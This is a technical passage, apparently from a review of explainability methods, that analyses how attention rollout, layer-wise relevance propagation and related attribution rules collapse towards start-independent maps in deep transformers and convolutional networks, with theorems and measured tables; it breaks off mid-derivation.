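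At α = 1, tokens in the middle of a long text lose almost all their weight. Chowdhury derives that, after L layers, a token at relative position x receives (ln(1/x))^(L−1)/(L − 1)! times an even share. For a token halfway through the text, this is less than a billionth of an even share after 12 layers. Adding skip connections to the formula raises it to 3.6% of an even share at α = 1/2 and 56% at α = 0.1. The last token also keeps at least (1 − α)^L of its own weight. The map is then high at both ends and low in the middle, which resembles the "lost in the middle" effect, the tendency of language models to use information in the middle of a long text poorly.

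Chowdhury compared this theory with the gradients of an untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B on 2,048 tokens and found a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing the model's positional encoding barely changed the profile. At least before training, the mask and the skip connections are enough to produce this shape.

### Why the eigenvalues understate the delay

A product of triangular matrices is triangular, and the eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries. The eigenvalues of R are therefore

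R_ii = the product over all layers of (1 − α_ℓ + α_ℓ A_ii),

where α_ℓ and A_ii belong to layer ℓ. Unlike in the earlier example with two alternating layers, we can multiply eigenvalues from different layers here, provided that we do so token by token.

The eigenvalues still give the wrong delay before the walk forgets its starting token. They are the diagonal entries R_ii, and each is the probability that a walk starting at token i never leaves it. With uniform attention, the largest entry after token 1's is (1 − α/2)^L, for token 2. But a walk from token 1,024 must first move back to the beginning of the text, and the diagonal entries don't measure how long that takes. At α = 1/2 and 24 layers, token 2's eigenvalue is 0.001, while κ is 0.15.

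Chowdhury's exact formula for the powers of the uniform matrix implies that, over many layers, κ(R) approaches (n − 1)(1 − α/2)^L. It therefore shrinks at the rate of the eigenvalue, but the factor n − 1 delays the collapse. With 1,024 tokens, the delay is about 10 layers at α = 1, 24 at α = 1/2 and 135 at α = 0.1.

Deleting the first token's column and rescaling the rest of the map stops helping as depth increases. The same calculation shows that a growing share of the walks that have not yet reached token 1 are at token 2, so the rescaled map collapses onto token 2.

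### The collapse theorem

The first token also dominates in the limit when attention is not uniform, as in real models. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for networks with one attention head per layer and no skip connections, which corresponds to α = 1. The proof assumes that the query and key matrices of all layers, and the products of the value matrices, stay below a fixed size. Under these assumptions, for every output token i, the share R_i1 tends to 1 as the number of layers L grows. For each later token j, the share R_ij is at most a constant times (1 − (j − 1)ε)^L, for some ε > 0.

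The assumptions keep the token vectors, and hence the attention scores, within fixed limits, so softmax gives every permitted token a weight of at least ε in every layer. At each layer, a walk at token j or later has a probability of at least (j − 1)ε of moving to one of the j − 1 tokens before j, and it can then never return to token j or later. Some condition like this is necessary, because attention that shrinks too fast from layer to layer can preserve the starting point, as in the earlier two-token example.

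Wu and colleagues extend the theorem to two other masks:

- With a sliding window, each token can attend only to the w most recent tokens, itself included. The map still collapses onto the first token, but more slowly. For a text of 8,192 tokens and a window of 512, a walk from the last token needs at least 17 layers to get to the first one, so κ(R) is exactly 1 in any shallower model.
- With a prefix mask, all tokens can attend to the first K tokens. The weight then collapses onto these K tokens as a group, and each of them keeps a positive share. How they divide the weight can depend on the text, so the limit need not be the same for every input.

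Positional encodings can have the opposite effect. ALiBi, for example, subtracts an amount m from each attention score for every token of distance, which favours recent tokens. Wu and colleagues show that after t layers the map peaks roughly t/(eᵐ − 1) tokens back, or about 10 tokens for m = 0.8 and 12 layers. A strong penalty can therefore keep the peak near the end of the text at a fixed depth, but each further layer moves it towards the beginning.

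They also trained small attention-only networks to look up an item's label in a short list, with the correct item equally likely to be in any position. Deeper networks favoured early items more strongly with every positional encoding they tried. This supports the theorem in networks close to those it describes, but the pretrained language models that people want to explain have skip connections.

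### Skip connections and total mixing

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, extend the theorem to layers with skip connections. This is a revised version of the paper that supplied the size ratio for α in the previous section. They allow a different mixing weight in each layer and prove that the outcome depends on the sum of these weights:

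- If α_1 + α_2 + … is infinite, every map collapses onto the first token.
- If the sum is finite, every token keeps a positive share of its own map, so the maps of later tokens do not collapse.

They also assume that the query and key matrices are bounded and that any positional penalties stay within a fixed range. They limit how much the value matrices can stretch vectors in total, weighting each layer by its α. In the infinite case, the weight outside the first token is at most exp(−ε(α_1 + … + α_L)).

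Any constant α leads to collapse, however small it is, because the sum grows without limit. The map also collapses when α_ℓ = 1/ℓ, but α_ℓ = 1/ℓ² is small enough to prevent it. A skip connection alone is therefore not enough to prevent collapse, and standard rollout, which uses α = 1/2 in every layer, collapses whenever the other assumptions hold.

Neither case determines what happens in a given model, since 48 numbers always have a finite sum. Applying the theorem would require a hypothetical extension of the model to infinite depth, and some extensions collapse while others don't. Herasimchyk and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't establish that the weights measured in real models belong to the finite case.

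The rates in these proofs are also too loose to be useful. The smallest weight ε cannot exceed 1/n, since the last token divides its attention among n tokens. For 1,024 tokens, the bound (1 − ε)^L therefore takes more than 3,000 layers to fall below 0.05, even in its best case, uniform attention. The actual number of layers needed in that case is 14. If attention scores in a row can differ by up to 5, the ε in Herasimchyk and colleagues' proof is so small that the bound takes about 455,000 layers to fall below 0.05.

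The sum of the weights is still informative at finite depth, because it is the average number of attention steps that a walk takes. In the uniform example, a walk over 1,024 tokens takes 8.5 attention steps on average to reach the first token. In a 24-layer model, a walk takes 2.4 attention steps on average if the average α is 0.1, and 12 if α = 1/2.

Herasimchyk and colleagues also prove two results that hold at any depth, assuming that a later token's attention never lies further towards the beginning than an earlier token's. Each added layer moves the last token's map towards the beginning of the text or leaves it in place, and lowering any α has the opposite effect. In the averaged matrices they built for real models, the assumption failed in at most 0.42% of the comparisons they checked, usually by a tiny amount.

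### Position profiles in ten language models

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested how well rollout predicts the influence of each position in ten pretrained decoders with 28 to 80 layers. They measured influence as the size of the gradient of the predicted next token's probability with respect to each input token, averaged over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens. They compared these averages with the last row of each of three rollouts, which used α = 1, α = 1/2 and an α measured in each layer.

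Their new definition of α is

α = (‖output‖ + ‖update‖ − ‖stream‖) / (2‖output‖),

where the output is the sum of the stream and the update. This takes the average of the update's own length and the length it adds to the stream, and divides it by the length of the output. An update one fifth as long as the stream and perpendicular to it gives α = 0.11, compared with 0.17 under the earlier ratio. But if the same update points directly against the stream, α is zero, even though attention has removed a fifth of the old vector. The new formula therefore doesn't solve the problem with updates that erase content.

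The table gives the distance between each rollout and the gradient profile. This distance is how far, on average, the weight must move to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the text's length.

| Model | Layers | α = 1 | α = 1/2 | Measured α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-RW-7B | 36 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| MPT-7B | 32 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| MPT-30B | 48 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 30 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
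| BLOOM-176B | 70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.11 |

With α = 1/2, the weight is typically about 150 tokens from where it should be, compared with about 25 for the measured α. In the deepest models, including the standard skip connection makes no visible difference. The results were similar when Herasimchyk and colleagues blanked out tokens instead of taking gradients.

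The first version of the paper studied five of these models, with 30 to 70 layers, on 1,000 texts of 2,048 tokens, and reported rank correlations with gradient influence. For BLOOM-176B the correlation rose from −0.57 with attention alone to 0.91 with measured skip connections, and for MPT-7B it rose from −0.43 to 0.88. The negative values mean that attention alone tended to rank positions in the opposite order from gradient influence.

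At 2,048 tokens, the advantage over standard rollout depends on the model. In the revised paper's test on Wikipedia texts, the distance for BLOOM-176B fell from 0.49 at α = 1/2 to 0.16 with the measured weights. For MPT-7B it fell only from 0.18 to 0.16, and for BLOOM-7B1 from 0.15 to 0.14. These two models have 32 and 30 layers and use ALiBi, which keeps most attention steps short, so a walk may have too few steps to reach the beginning of a long text even at α = 1/2.

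The formula for α also matters. Across the ten models at 256 tokens, the average distance was 0.24 with the older ratio of sizes and 0.10 with the new formula. The older ratio did better for MPT-7B, BLOOM-7B1 and BLOOM-176B, but much worse for Qwen2.5-72B, where its distance was 0.48.

Chowdhury objects that weights measured in trained models can't show whether the shape comes from the architecture or from training. That is a fair objection to calling the shape architectural, but it doesn't affect the choice of α for explaining a trained model. Herasimchyk and colleagues also tested the role of α directly by multiplying all attention outputs in six of the models by 0.8 or 1.2. Rollout correctly predicted whether the influence of the first 26 and the last 26 tokens would rise or fall in all 24 comparisons, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. It usually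 overestimated the size of the change. In BLOOM-7B1, for example, it predicted that weaker attention would raise the share of the last 26 tokens by 8.4 percentage points, but the measured increase was 2.3.

These comparisons all use averages over many texts, so they don't show that rollout explains any single text well. For the five ALiBi models (Falcon, MPT and BLOOM), Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the text's influence from the attention matrices, leaving only the mask and the distance penalty. Every text then has the same attention matrices, so the resulting map cannot show which words mattered in a particular sentence, however well it matches the average profile.

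For the other five models, they weighted attention by its effect on the update. They measured how much shorter a token's update would become without each source token's contribution, set negative results to zero and rescaled each row to sum to one. So none of the table's columns show ordinary rollout from raw attention matrices. But all three columns use the same matrices for a given model, so the large errors at α = 1/2 come from the mixing weight.

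### Attention sinks at the first token

Trained decoders often give the first token far more than an even share of attention. Balasubramanian (2026), in *All Routes Lead to Collapse*, measured the largest share that any one token receives in nine GPT-2 and Pythia models, using texts of 128 tokens, where an even share would be 0.008. The average largest share passed 0.20 within the first quarter of the layers in every model and peaked between 0.57 and 0.78. The token that receives this share, called the attention sink, is often but not always the first.

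Wu and colleagues attribute sinks to the mask, which makes the first token a direct or indirect source for all others. This fits earlier observations that models with sliding windows have a sink at the start of the whole text, not at the start of each window, and that models with prefix masks have sinks throughout the prefix. But the theorem is about the product of many layers, whereas a sink is a pattern within one layer. Uniform attention collapses onto the first token without having a sink in any layer, and encoders have sinks without a causal mask. Balasubramanian instead traces sinks to the way attention compares content, and found similar but weaker concentration in recurrent models, which have no attention matrices. The mask may determine where a sink forms without causing it.

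Attention sinks at the first token speed up the collapse. If every later token gives the first one the same share s of its attention in every layer, then κ(R) = (1 − αs)^L. With s = 0.6 and α = 1/2, only 1.4% of a later token's weight remains on tokens other than the first after 12 layers. Under uniform attention, the last of 1,024 tokens would still have at least 71% of its weight on tokens other than the first.

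Much of this collapse can be an artefact of standard rollout, which counts attention to a sink in full even if the sink's value vector is small. A walk that wrongly lands on a sink can leave at the next layer in an encoder, but in a decoder it stays there, so the errors of all the layers accumulate on the first token.

Suppose the first token's transformed vector is one twentieth as long as those of the other tokens, whose length we take as 1. With s = 0.6, the first token contributes 0.03 to each update and the other tokens contribute 0.40, so the first token's true share is about 7%. With α = 1/2, it then receives 35% of the map after 12 layers instead of 98.6%. The update is also short, with a length of at most 0.43. If the stream has length 1, the ratio of sizes gives α = 0.30, and the first token's part of the map falls to 22%.

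## Relevance rules that pass on only positive contributions

Unlike rollout, relevance propagation starts from the score of a chosen class, so its maps can differ between classes. But if it passes on only positive contributions, it is also a Markov chain, and in several image classifiers the relevance stops depending on the class long before it reaches the pixels.

### From a class score to a map of pixels

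Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides a class score among the parts of the input. It works with single neurons instead of tokens. A neuron v multiplies the output x_u of each neuron u in the layer below by a weight w_uv and adds up the products. It then usually applies a ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. The product z_uv = w_uv x_u is the contribution of u to v.

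At the start, the neuron for the chosen class holds all the relevance, and the amount is its score. Each neuron then passes its relevance R_v to the layer below in proportion to the contributions it received. The basic rule, known as LRP-0 or LRP-z, is

R_u = Σ_v (z_uv / Σ_r z_rv) R_v.

A neuron with relevance 2 that received contributions of 3, 1 and −2 passes on relevance of 3, 1 and −2. The total stays at 2, and the finished map adds up to the class score.

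In networks made of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling (which keeps only the largest of several values), LRP-0 gives the same map as multiplying each input by its gradient. Such maps are noisy. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) reports that in VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, half of the relevance is negative and the sign alternates from pixel to pixel.

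The z⁺ rule gives cleaner maps by ignoring negative contributions. With z⁺ = max(z, 0), it is

R_u = Σ_v (z⁺_uv / Σ_r z⁺_rv) R_v.

The neuron in the example now passes on 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The rule is also called LRP-α1β0, after a family of rules that multiply the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, then subtract the second from the first, with α − β = 1. This α is not the mixing weight. Deep Taylor decomposition, a theory that derives relevance rules from Taylor expansions of each layer, uses the z⁺ rule for every layer that follows a ReLU.

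### A Markov chain over neurons

For each layer, let P be the matrix with entries P_vu = z⁺_uv / Σ_r z⁺_rv. No entry is negative and each row sums to one, so P is row-stochastic. Its states are neurons, and the relevance of a pixel is the class score times the probability that a walk from the class neuron ends at that pixel. These matrices are usually rectangular because layers differ in size, but κ and its product rule still apply.

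Excitation backpropagation uses the same rule, and *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) described it as a Markov chain from the outset. The walk starts at an output neuron and moves down layer by layer until it reaches the bottom layer, where it stays. At each step, it ignores negative weights and moves to a neuron in the next layer with probability proportional to that neuron's activation times the connecting weight.

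Biases and skip connections change the chain slightly. A bias, the constant that most neurons add to their sum, can be treated as an extra input where the walk may end. In VGG-16, an average of 16% of the class score ends at biases. Where a skip connection joins a layer's output, the rule divides relevance between the two branches according to their positive contributions. The weight of the skip connection therefore depends on the activations, whereas standard rollout fixes it at one half.

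Two classes start on different neurons, so their starting distributions are at a total-variation distance of 1, and the distance between their final maps is at most κ of the product of all the layer matrices. Suppose the "cat" neuron receives contributions of 2 and 1 from two neurons below it, and the "dog" neuron receives 1 and 2. One layer down, the distributions are (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), which are 1/3 apart. If the next two layers have the same matrix, the distance falls to 1/9 and then 1/27. The total relevance in each map still equals the class score, but the pattern hardly depends on the class.

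### The shrinking cone

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved a theorem about such products. They write each matrix transposed, so that the columns of the product A_1 A_2 ⋯ A_n are the maps of the individual neurons in layer n, with A_1 nearest the input. The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- No matrix has negative entries, and the sizes of the matrices stay bounded.
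- The matrices approach a limit as n grows. If they have several shapes, those of each shape approach their own limit.
- The limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles to each other.

The product then converges to a rank-one matrix cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors. Multiplying this matrix by any relevance vector r gives c times the number γᵀr. The starting vector r can therefore change only the size and sign of the map, and users normally rescale maps before displaying them.

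The proof can be pictured geometrically. The columns of A_1 are nonnegative, so they span a cone within the region where all coordinates are nonnegative. Each column of A_1 A_2 is a nonnegative combination of the columns of A_1, so it lies inside that cone. Multiplying by each further matrix gives a cone inside the previous one, and under the theorem's conditions the cones shrink to a single direction.

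For the z⁺ rule, the theorem also follows from the product rule for κ. Two nonnegative columns are at right angles only if no neuron has a positive entry in both. The third condition therefore means that the maps of any two neurons overlap, so κ of the limit is below 1. If this limiting κ is 0.7, each additional layer eventually multiplies the bound on κ by about 0.7. This proves that convergence is exponential, which Sixt and colleagues showed only by simulation. They modelled the layer sizes on VGG-16 and found that random positive matrices collapsed to a single direction, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications.

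The theorem does not hold for all nonnegative matrices, however. The matrix [[1, 1], [0, 2]] meets the stated conditions, and its n-th power is [[1, 2ⁿ − 1], [0, 2ⁿ]]. The first column always points along (1, 0), while the second approaches the direction (1, 1), so two different starts give maps that stay about 45° apart. The proof rescales the columns of the product to length one but doesn't adjust the coefficients that multiply them. This doesn't matter under the z⁺ rule, because the columns sum to one and so their lengths can't differ much.

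The theorem also concerns infinitely many layers and gives no rate for a particular network. A calculation with random weights shows how fast the dependence on the class can fade in dense layers, where every neuron takes input from all the neurons in the layer below. Suppose the weights are independent normal numbers with mean zero, and all active neurons have the same output. One step down from the top, the distributions for two classes are about 0.71 apart, however wide the layer is. The next step averages over many neurons, so their individual differences mostly cancel. VGG-16 ends in three dense layers, two of which have 4,096 neurons. If a tenth of these neurons are active, the distance is about 0.06 after two steps and 0.004 after three. Trained weights are not random, but the distributions for different classes could plausibly be almost identical before the walk leaves the dense layers.

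Walks forget their starting point more slowly in convolutional layers. Each neuron takes input from only a small window of the layer below, so two walks that are far apart in the image have no next neuron in common, and κ is 1 for a single layer. If the windows are one position wide, walks at different positions never meet, although they can still forget which channel (which feature at that position) they started from. With the usual windows of 3 × 3 positions, neighbouring walks gradually mix, and on a small grid a walk can reach most positions within a few layers.

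### Birkhoff–Hopf contraction

The coefficient κ applies only to matrices whose rows sum to one. For other positive matrices, a classical theorem of Birkhoff and Hopf gives a contraction factor that doesn't depend on the scale of the vectors. It uses Hilbert's projective distance between two positive vectors x and y:

d(x, y) = ln [max_i (x_i / y_i) / min_i (x_i / y_i)].

The distance is zero when one vector is a multiple of the other, so it compares maps as users see them after rescaling. Let the projective diameter Δ of a matrix A be the largest distance between any two of its columns,

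Δ = max over i, j, k, l of ln [A_ik A_jl / (A_jk A_il)].

If we multiply two positive vectors by A, the distance between the results is at most tanh(Δ/4) times the original distance, and no smaller factor works for every pair.

For [[2, 1], [1, 2]], the largest ratio is (2 × 2)/(1 × 1) = 4, so Δ = ln 4 and tanh(Δ/4) = 1/3. Dividing each row by its sum also gives κ = 1/3, though the two coefficients generally differ.

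If all entries of a matrix lie within a factor of r of one another, then tanh(Δ/4) is at most (r − 1)/(r + 1). For r = 10, this bound is 0.82. After 16 such layers, the distance between any two maps is at most ln 100 × 0.82¹⁵, or about 0.23. The ratio between the two maps then varies by a factor of at most 1.26 from one pixel to another. This guarantee is stronger than a small total-variation distance because it also covers pixels with very little relevance.

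The theorem's main limitation is that it doesn't guarantee contraction when one column has a zero where another has a positive entry, because Δ is then infinite and the factor is 1. This happens for [[1, 1], [0, 2]] and for most z⁺ matrices, since every negative weight becomes a zero. One can multiply the matrices of several layers together until all entries are positive and apply the theorem to the product. κ is more convenient for the z⁺ rule because it can be below 1 even when many entries are zero.

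### Measuring the collapse in convolutional networks

Sixt and colleagues tested a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers, trained on CIFAR-10, and two larger ImageNet networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the latter of which has skip connections and only one dense layer. They used 200 validation images and many attribution rules. Besides the z⁺ methods, the rules included guided backpropagation, Deconv and RectGrad, which discard negative or small gradients, and PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which estimate the part of a neuron's input that carries its signal.

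They call their measure of forgetting *cosine similarity convergence*. They replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with a vector of random normal numbers and propagated it down as usual. They repeated this with a second random vector and computed the cosine of the angle between the two results at each lower layer. If the product has rank one, both results lie on the same line, and the cosine is 1, or −1 if their signs differ. They used five random vectors per image, for 1,000 backward paths in total.

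All the rules except LRP-z and DeepLIFT reached a cosine of at least 0.99, although LRP-α5β4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. The median cosine for the z⁺ rule exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. LRP-α2β1 also converged even though its matrices can contain negative entries, so a few negative entries do not always prevent a collapse.

Two vectors of length one with a cosine of 0.99 are still 0.14 apart. In convolutional layers, the cosine is also calculated separately at each image position, so a value near 1 shows that the start no longer affects the mix of channels at each position. It may still affect how much relevance each position receives.

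The random-logit test compared the finished map for the correct class with the one for a randomly chosen class, using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that is 1 for identical images. SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging rules and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. A second test compared the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on a single image in VGG-16. After rescaling, the two maps differed by only 0.0004 in L1 norm.

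The weight-randomisation test replaces the network's weights with random ones, from the last layer down to the first. The maps from converging rules stayed almost the same even after some convolutional layers had random weights, apart from occasional changes of sign. As with rollout, we would expect this if κ of the lower layers' product is small.

*Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) repeated the class comparison by measuring the average distance between ImageNet maps for different classes. Deep Taylor decomposition had a larger average distance than guided backpropagation or Deconv, but only because, for some images, one class had a negative score and its map was entirely zero. For other images, the two classes' maps were almost identical.

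### How DeepLIFT keeps the class

DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its value for a reference input, such as a blurred copy of the image. It keeps two relevance values for every neuron, r⁺ for the part of the change above the reference and r⁻ for the part below. At a linear layer, a neuron that is above its reference receives

W⁺ᵀr⁺ + W⁻ᵀr⁻,

where W⁺ contains the layer's positive weights and W⁻ its negative weights. When r⁺ and r⁻ are equal, this is simply Wᵀr, the step that ordinary gradients take. The matrix W has entries of both signs, so terms can cancel and the cone argument doesn't apply.

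Sixt and colleagues checked this explanation with a modified DeepLIFT in which positive weights act only on r⁺ and negative weights only on r⁻. Multiplying repeatedly by W⁺ gives a product of nonnegative matrices. Multiplying repeatedly by W⁻ does too, if we take the layers in pairs, because the product of two matrices without positive entries has no negative ones. The modified DeepLIFT converged about as fast as the z⁺ rule, although rounding problems spoiled the measurement in the lowest layers of ResNet-50. Tracking the positive and negative parts separately is therefore not enough to keep DeepLIFT from collapsing in these networks; the two parts must also feed into each other.

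### Composite and contrastive rules

Composite rules use LRP-z in the dense layers and the z⁺ rule or LRP-α2β1 in the convolutional ones. They make VGG-16 maps depend on the class again, as we would expect if the class is lost mainly in the dense layers. But the convolutional part of the product still collapses at each position. If it has collapsed completely, the finished map is

Σ_g m_g c_g,

where m_g is the total relevance that arrives at position g of the last convolutional layer, and c_g is a fixed pattern of pixels. The class affects only the numbers m_g.

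Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, give the example of a last layer with 8 × 8 positions. The class can then brighten or darken 64 regions of the map, but it can't change the details within them. The maps also remain insensitive to the weights of the later convolutional layers. Composite rules help less in ResNet-50, because only one layer is dense and the last convolutional layers work on a 7 × 7 grid. A few 3 × 3 windows cover most of this grid, and Sixt and colleagues found that the whole map still converged.

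Contrastive rules instead subtract one map from another. Zhang and colleagues pair each output neuron, such as "elephant", with an imaginary opposite, "not elephant", whose weights have the reverse sign. Just below the output, they subtract the opposite's relevance vector from the original neuron's. They then send the difference down by the usual rule and keep only the positive part of the result. On a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the ordinary map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra, while the contrastive map picked out the elephant more clearly.

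The subtraction removes what the two maps have in common, but the remaining difference still shrinks. If μ and ν are the two distributions just below the output and Q is the product of the layers below, the difference is (μ − ν)Q, and the absolute values of its entries sum to at most 2κ(Q). Rescaling can make a tiny difference visible, which is useful as long as rounding errors are smaller than the difference. As the product gets deeper, the difference normally settles into a single direction, and then all pairs of classes give the same contrastive map up to sign. Sixt and colleagues likewise conclude that adding more dense layers would make contrastive maps insensitive to the class. Reading the map from an intermediate layer, as Zhang and colleagues do, can reduce the problem because it leaves fewer matrices in the product.

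### Objections to the evidence

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue that weight randomisation is a poor way to rank attribution methods. They prove that SSIM favours noisy maps, because two unrelated random maps have no covariance and so get a very low similarity score. They also show that neurons with large activations below the randomised layers are still likely to contribute most to the output. In ResNet-34, which has skip connections, the class scores before and after randomising a layer remained correlated, so a faithful map should stay partly the same.

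These are good reasons not to prefer a method that scores 0.4 to one that scores 0.8. But they don't explain why maps for different classes are nearly identical in the random-logit test, which leaves all the weights in place. They also don't affect the theorem or the cosine measurements. Binder and colleagues accept that randomisation can test whether a map responds to the weights at all.

They also point out that guided backpropagation and several LRP rules do better than gradients in occlusion tests, which hide the most relevant parts of an image and measure how much the prediction changes. Gibaru and Nyiri's 2026 measurements on VGG-16 show that a map can do well in such tests without depending on the class. The table gives the rank correlation between the maps for the two highest-scoring classes, a faithfulness score based on blurring image patches (higher is better), and the share of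 relevance that falls on the animal in pet photographs. Their version of LRP-α2β1 conserves relevance at every neuron.

| Rule | Correlation between two classes | Faithfulness | Share on the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.76 | 0.053 | 0.74 |
| z⁺ | 1.00 | 0.431 | 0.82 |
| LRP-α2β1 | 1.00 | 0.431 | 0.86 |
| Random map | not measured | −0.001 | 0.58 |

The z⁺ rule ranks the pixels in the same order for both classes, yet it scores far higher than LRP-0 on faithfulness. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so blurring its prominent features probably lowers the score of the predicted class, whichever class the map was meant to explain. A map can therefore score high on faithfulness for such images even if it does not depend on the class at all.

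Another objection, raised by Arras and colleagues in 2022, was that the collapse might matter only in extremely deep networks. They had found that z⁺ maps highlighted the right objects in a model that answers questions about pictures of simple shapes. Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of model, which reached 93.5% accuracy, and compared 1,000 maps. Asking a different question changed the maps considerably, because the question is part of the model's input and alters the activations from which the rule builds its matrices. Explaining a wrong answer to the same question did not visibly change the maps.

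*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) gives a different explanation of why maps survive randomisation. It shows that discarding negative terms aligns the backward signal with the input. In a network with one hidden layer, many neurons and random weights with no preferred direction, the resulting map is approximately the input image. The explanation also applies to guided backpropagation and RectGrad, which the theorem of Sixt and colleagues doesn't cover because they aren't products of fixed nonnegative matrices.

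Zheng and colleagues present one experiment on VGG-16 as evidence against the rank-one explanation. They set most of the upper weights to zero instead of randomising them, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to each dense layer and the first row and column of each convolutional window. The maps lost much of their content, although Zheng and colleagues say the theorem implies that no change to the upper layers should matter. That would follow only if the map did not depend at all on how relevance was distributed when it entered the lower layers. In a convolutional network, the map can be independent of the channel where relevance enters and still depend on the position. The first dense layer of VGG-16 has 25,088 inputs, so keeping 0.25% leaves about 63, and many positions receive no relevance. In the formula for composite rules, this sets many of the numbers m_g to zero without changing the patterns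 c_g.

Another of their experiments supports the rank-one explanation. They started the backward pass from either the largest 10% or the smallest 10% of the active neurons in a given layer. The two maps differed when that layer was near the input and were the same when it was near the output. For the z⁺ rule, we would expect this if κ of the lower layers falls as their number grows. The two accounts are compatible, since alignment describes the common map and the theorem explains why different starts produce it.

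### From convolutional networks to transformers

All these measurements used convolutional networks. The theorem doesn't depend on the architecture, so it also applies to a transformer if the rule's matrices meet its conditions and conserve relevance. This is less clear for transformers than for ReLU networks, because transformers have hidden values of both signs, and the z⁺ rule cannot pass on the relevance of a neuron that received no positive contributions. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network that also has hidden values of both signs, Gibaru and Nyiri found that the rule lost part of the class score.

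Relevance methods for transformers also rarely use the z⁺ rule throughout. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses it only for steps that reduce the image's resolution, such as merging neighbouring tokens. *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (2023) describes a relevance method by Chefer and colleagues as the most class-sensitive method its authors knew of for these models. That method combines relevance with the gradients of the class score at the attention layers, so the class affects the matrices as well as the starting point.

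We therefore can't infer from the convolutional results how quickly a given rule loses information about the class in a transformer. Cosine similarity convergence would be a practical way to measure this, because comparing random starts takes only a few backward passes per image. Calculating κ for the full matrix takes much more computation, since a vision transformer with 197 tokens and 768 channels has 151,296 hidden values per layer.

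## Choosing an aggregation rule for a deep transformer

Standard attention rollout forgets its starting point because it multiplies nonnegative matrices, gives attention half the weight in every layer, and uses the output being explained only to pick a row of the product. Other aggregation rules change one or more of these choices. Few researchers have measured how these rules behave as depth grows, so the statements about depth below are theoretical predictions unless a measurement is given.

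### Maximum flow instead of a product

Attention flow, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed alongside rollout, treats each entry of a rollout factor as the capacity of a pipe from a token to a token one layer down. The score of input token j is the maximum flow from the output token to j. The narrowest pipe on a route limits how much the route can carry, whereas rollout weights a route by the product of all the entries along it. Routes that share a pipe also share its capacity, so the scores can't be computed as a matrix product, and the bounds on κ don't apply.

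Attention flow can still become independent of its starting token. The edges leaving the output token have a total capacity of 1, and those entering input token j have a total capacity equal to the sum of column j in the lowest factor. The flow can't exceed either number, wherever it starts. Suppose N tokens attend uniformly and α = 1/2. The maximum flow between two different tokens is then 1/(2N) through one layer, 1/2 through two, and 1 − 1/(2N) through three. Through four or more layers it is 1, and every starting token gives every input token the same score.

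Abnar and Zuidema's six-layer model shows a plateau like the one predicted. The correlation between the class token's flow and the blank-out scores rose from 0.32 at layer 1 to 0.44 at layer 2 and 0.70 at layer 3, then stayed at 0.70 or 0.71. Rollout's correlation kept rising, from 0.51 at layer 3 to 0.71 at layer 6. Attention was almost uniform above the third layer, so saturated flow would explain the plateau, although Abnar and Zuidema did not compare flows from different starting tokens.

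Because each input token has its own maximum flow, the scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, and a high score for a sink doesn't lower the others as it does in rollout. But saturated scores distinguish poorly between tokens. The skip connection alone makes every column of the lowest factor sum to at least 1/2, so once the flow reaches its limit, all scores lie between 1/2 and 1. Tokens that receive little attention approach this limit slowly, because the flow to token j from any other token is at most half the attention that j receives from other tokens, added up over all layers.

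Computing time is a further drawback. It grows as L²N⁴ for flow, compared with LN² for rollout.

### Factors close to the identity

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, keep the matrix product but change its factors to F = I + E. To compute E, they multiply the gradient of the class score with respect to each attention weight by that weight's relevance, which they get from a form of relevance propagation. They then replace negative results with zero and average over the heads. The final map is the class token's row of F_L ⋯ F_1.

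The gradient corrects one of rollout's errors, the excess weight it gives to attention sinks with small value vectors. An attention head's output for token i is the sum of A_ij V_j over all tokens j, where V_j is token j's value vector. The derivative of the class score with respect to A_ij is therefore the dot product of V_j with the score's gradient with respect to that output. If a sink's value vector is small, this derivative is small too, however much attention the sink receives.

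The rows of F don't sum to one, but a nonnegative product is still a Markov chain after a change of weights. Let s_ℓ(i) be the sum of row i in the product of the lowest ℓ factors, with s_0 = 1. The matrix with entries

P_ℓ(i, j) = F_ℓ(i, j) s_(ℓ−1)(j) / s_ℓ(i)

is row-stochastic, and P_L ⋯ P_1 is the original product with every row rescaled to sum to one. We can therefore compute κ for this rule as for rollout.

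How fast κ falls depends on the size of E. If we write E_ℓ = εB_ℓ and multiply out the product, we get

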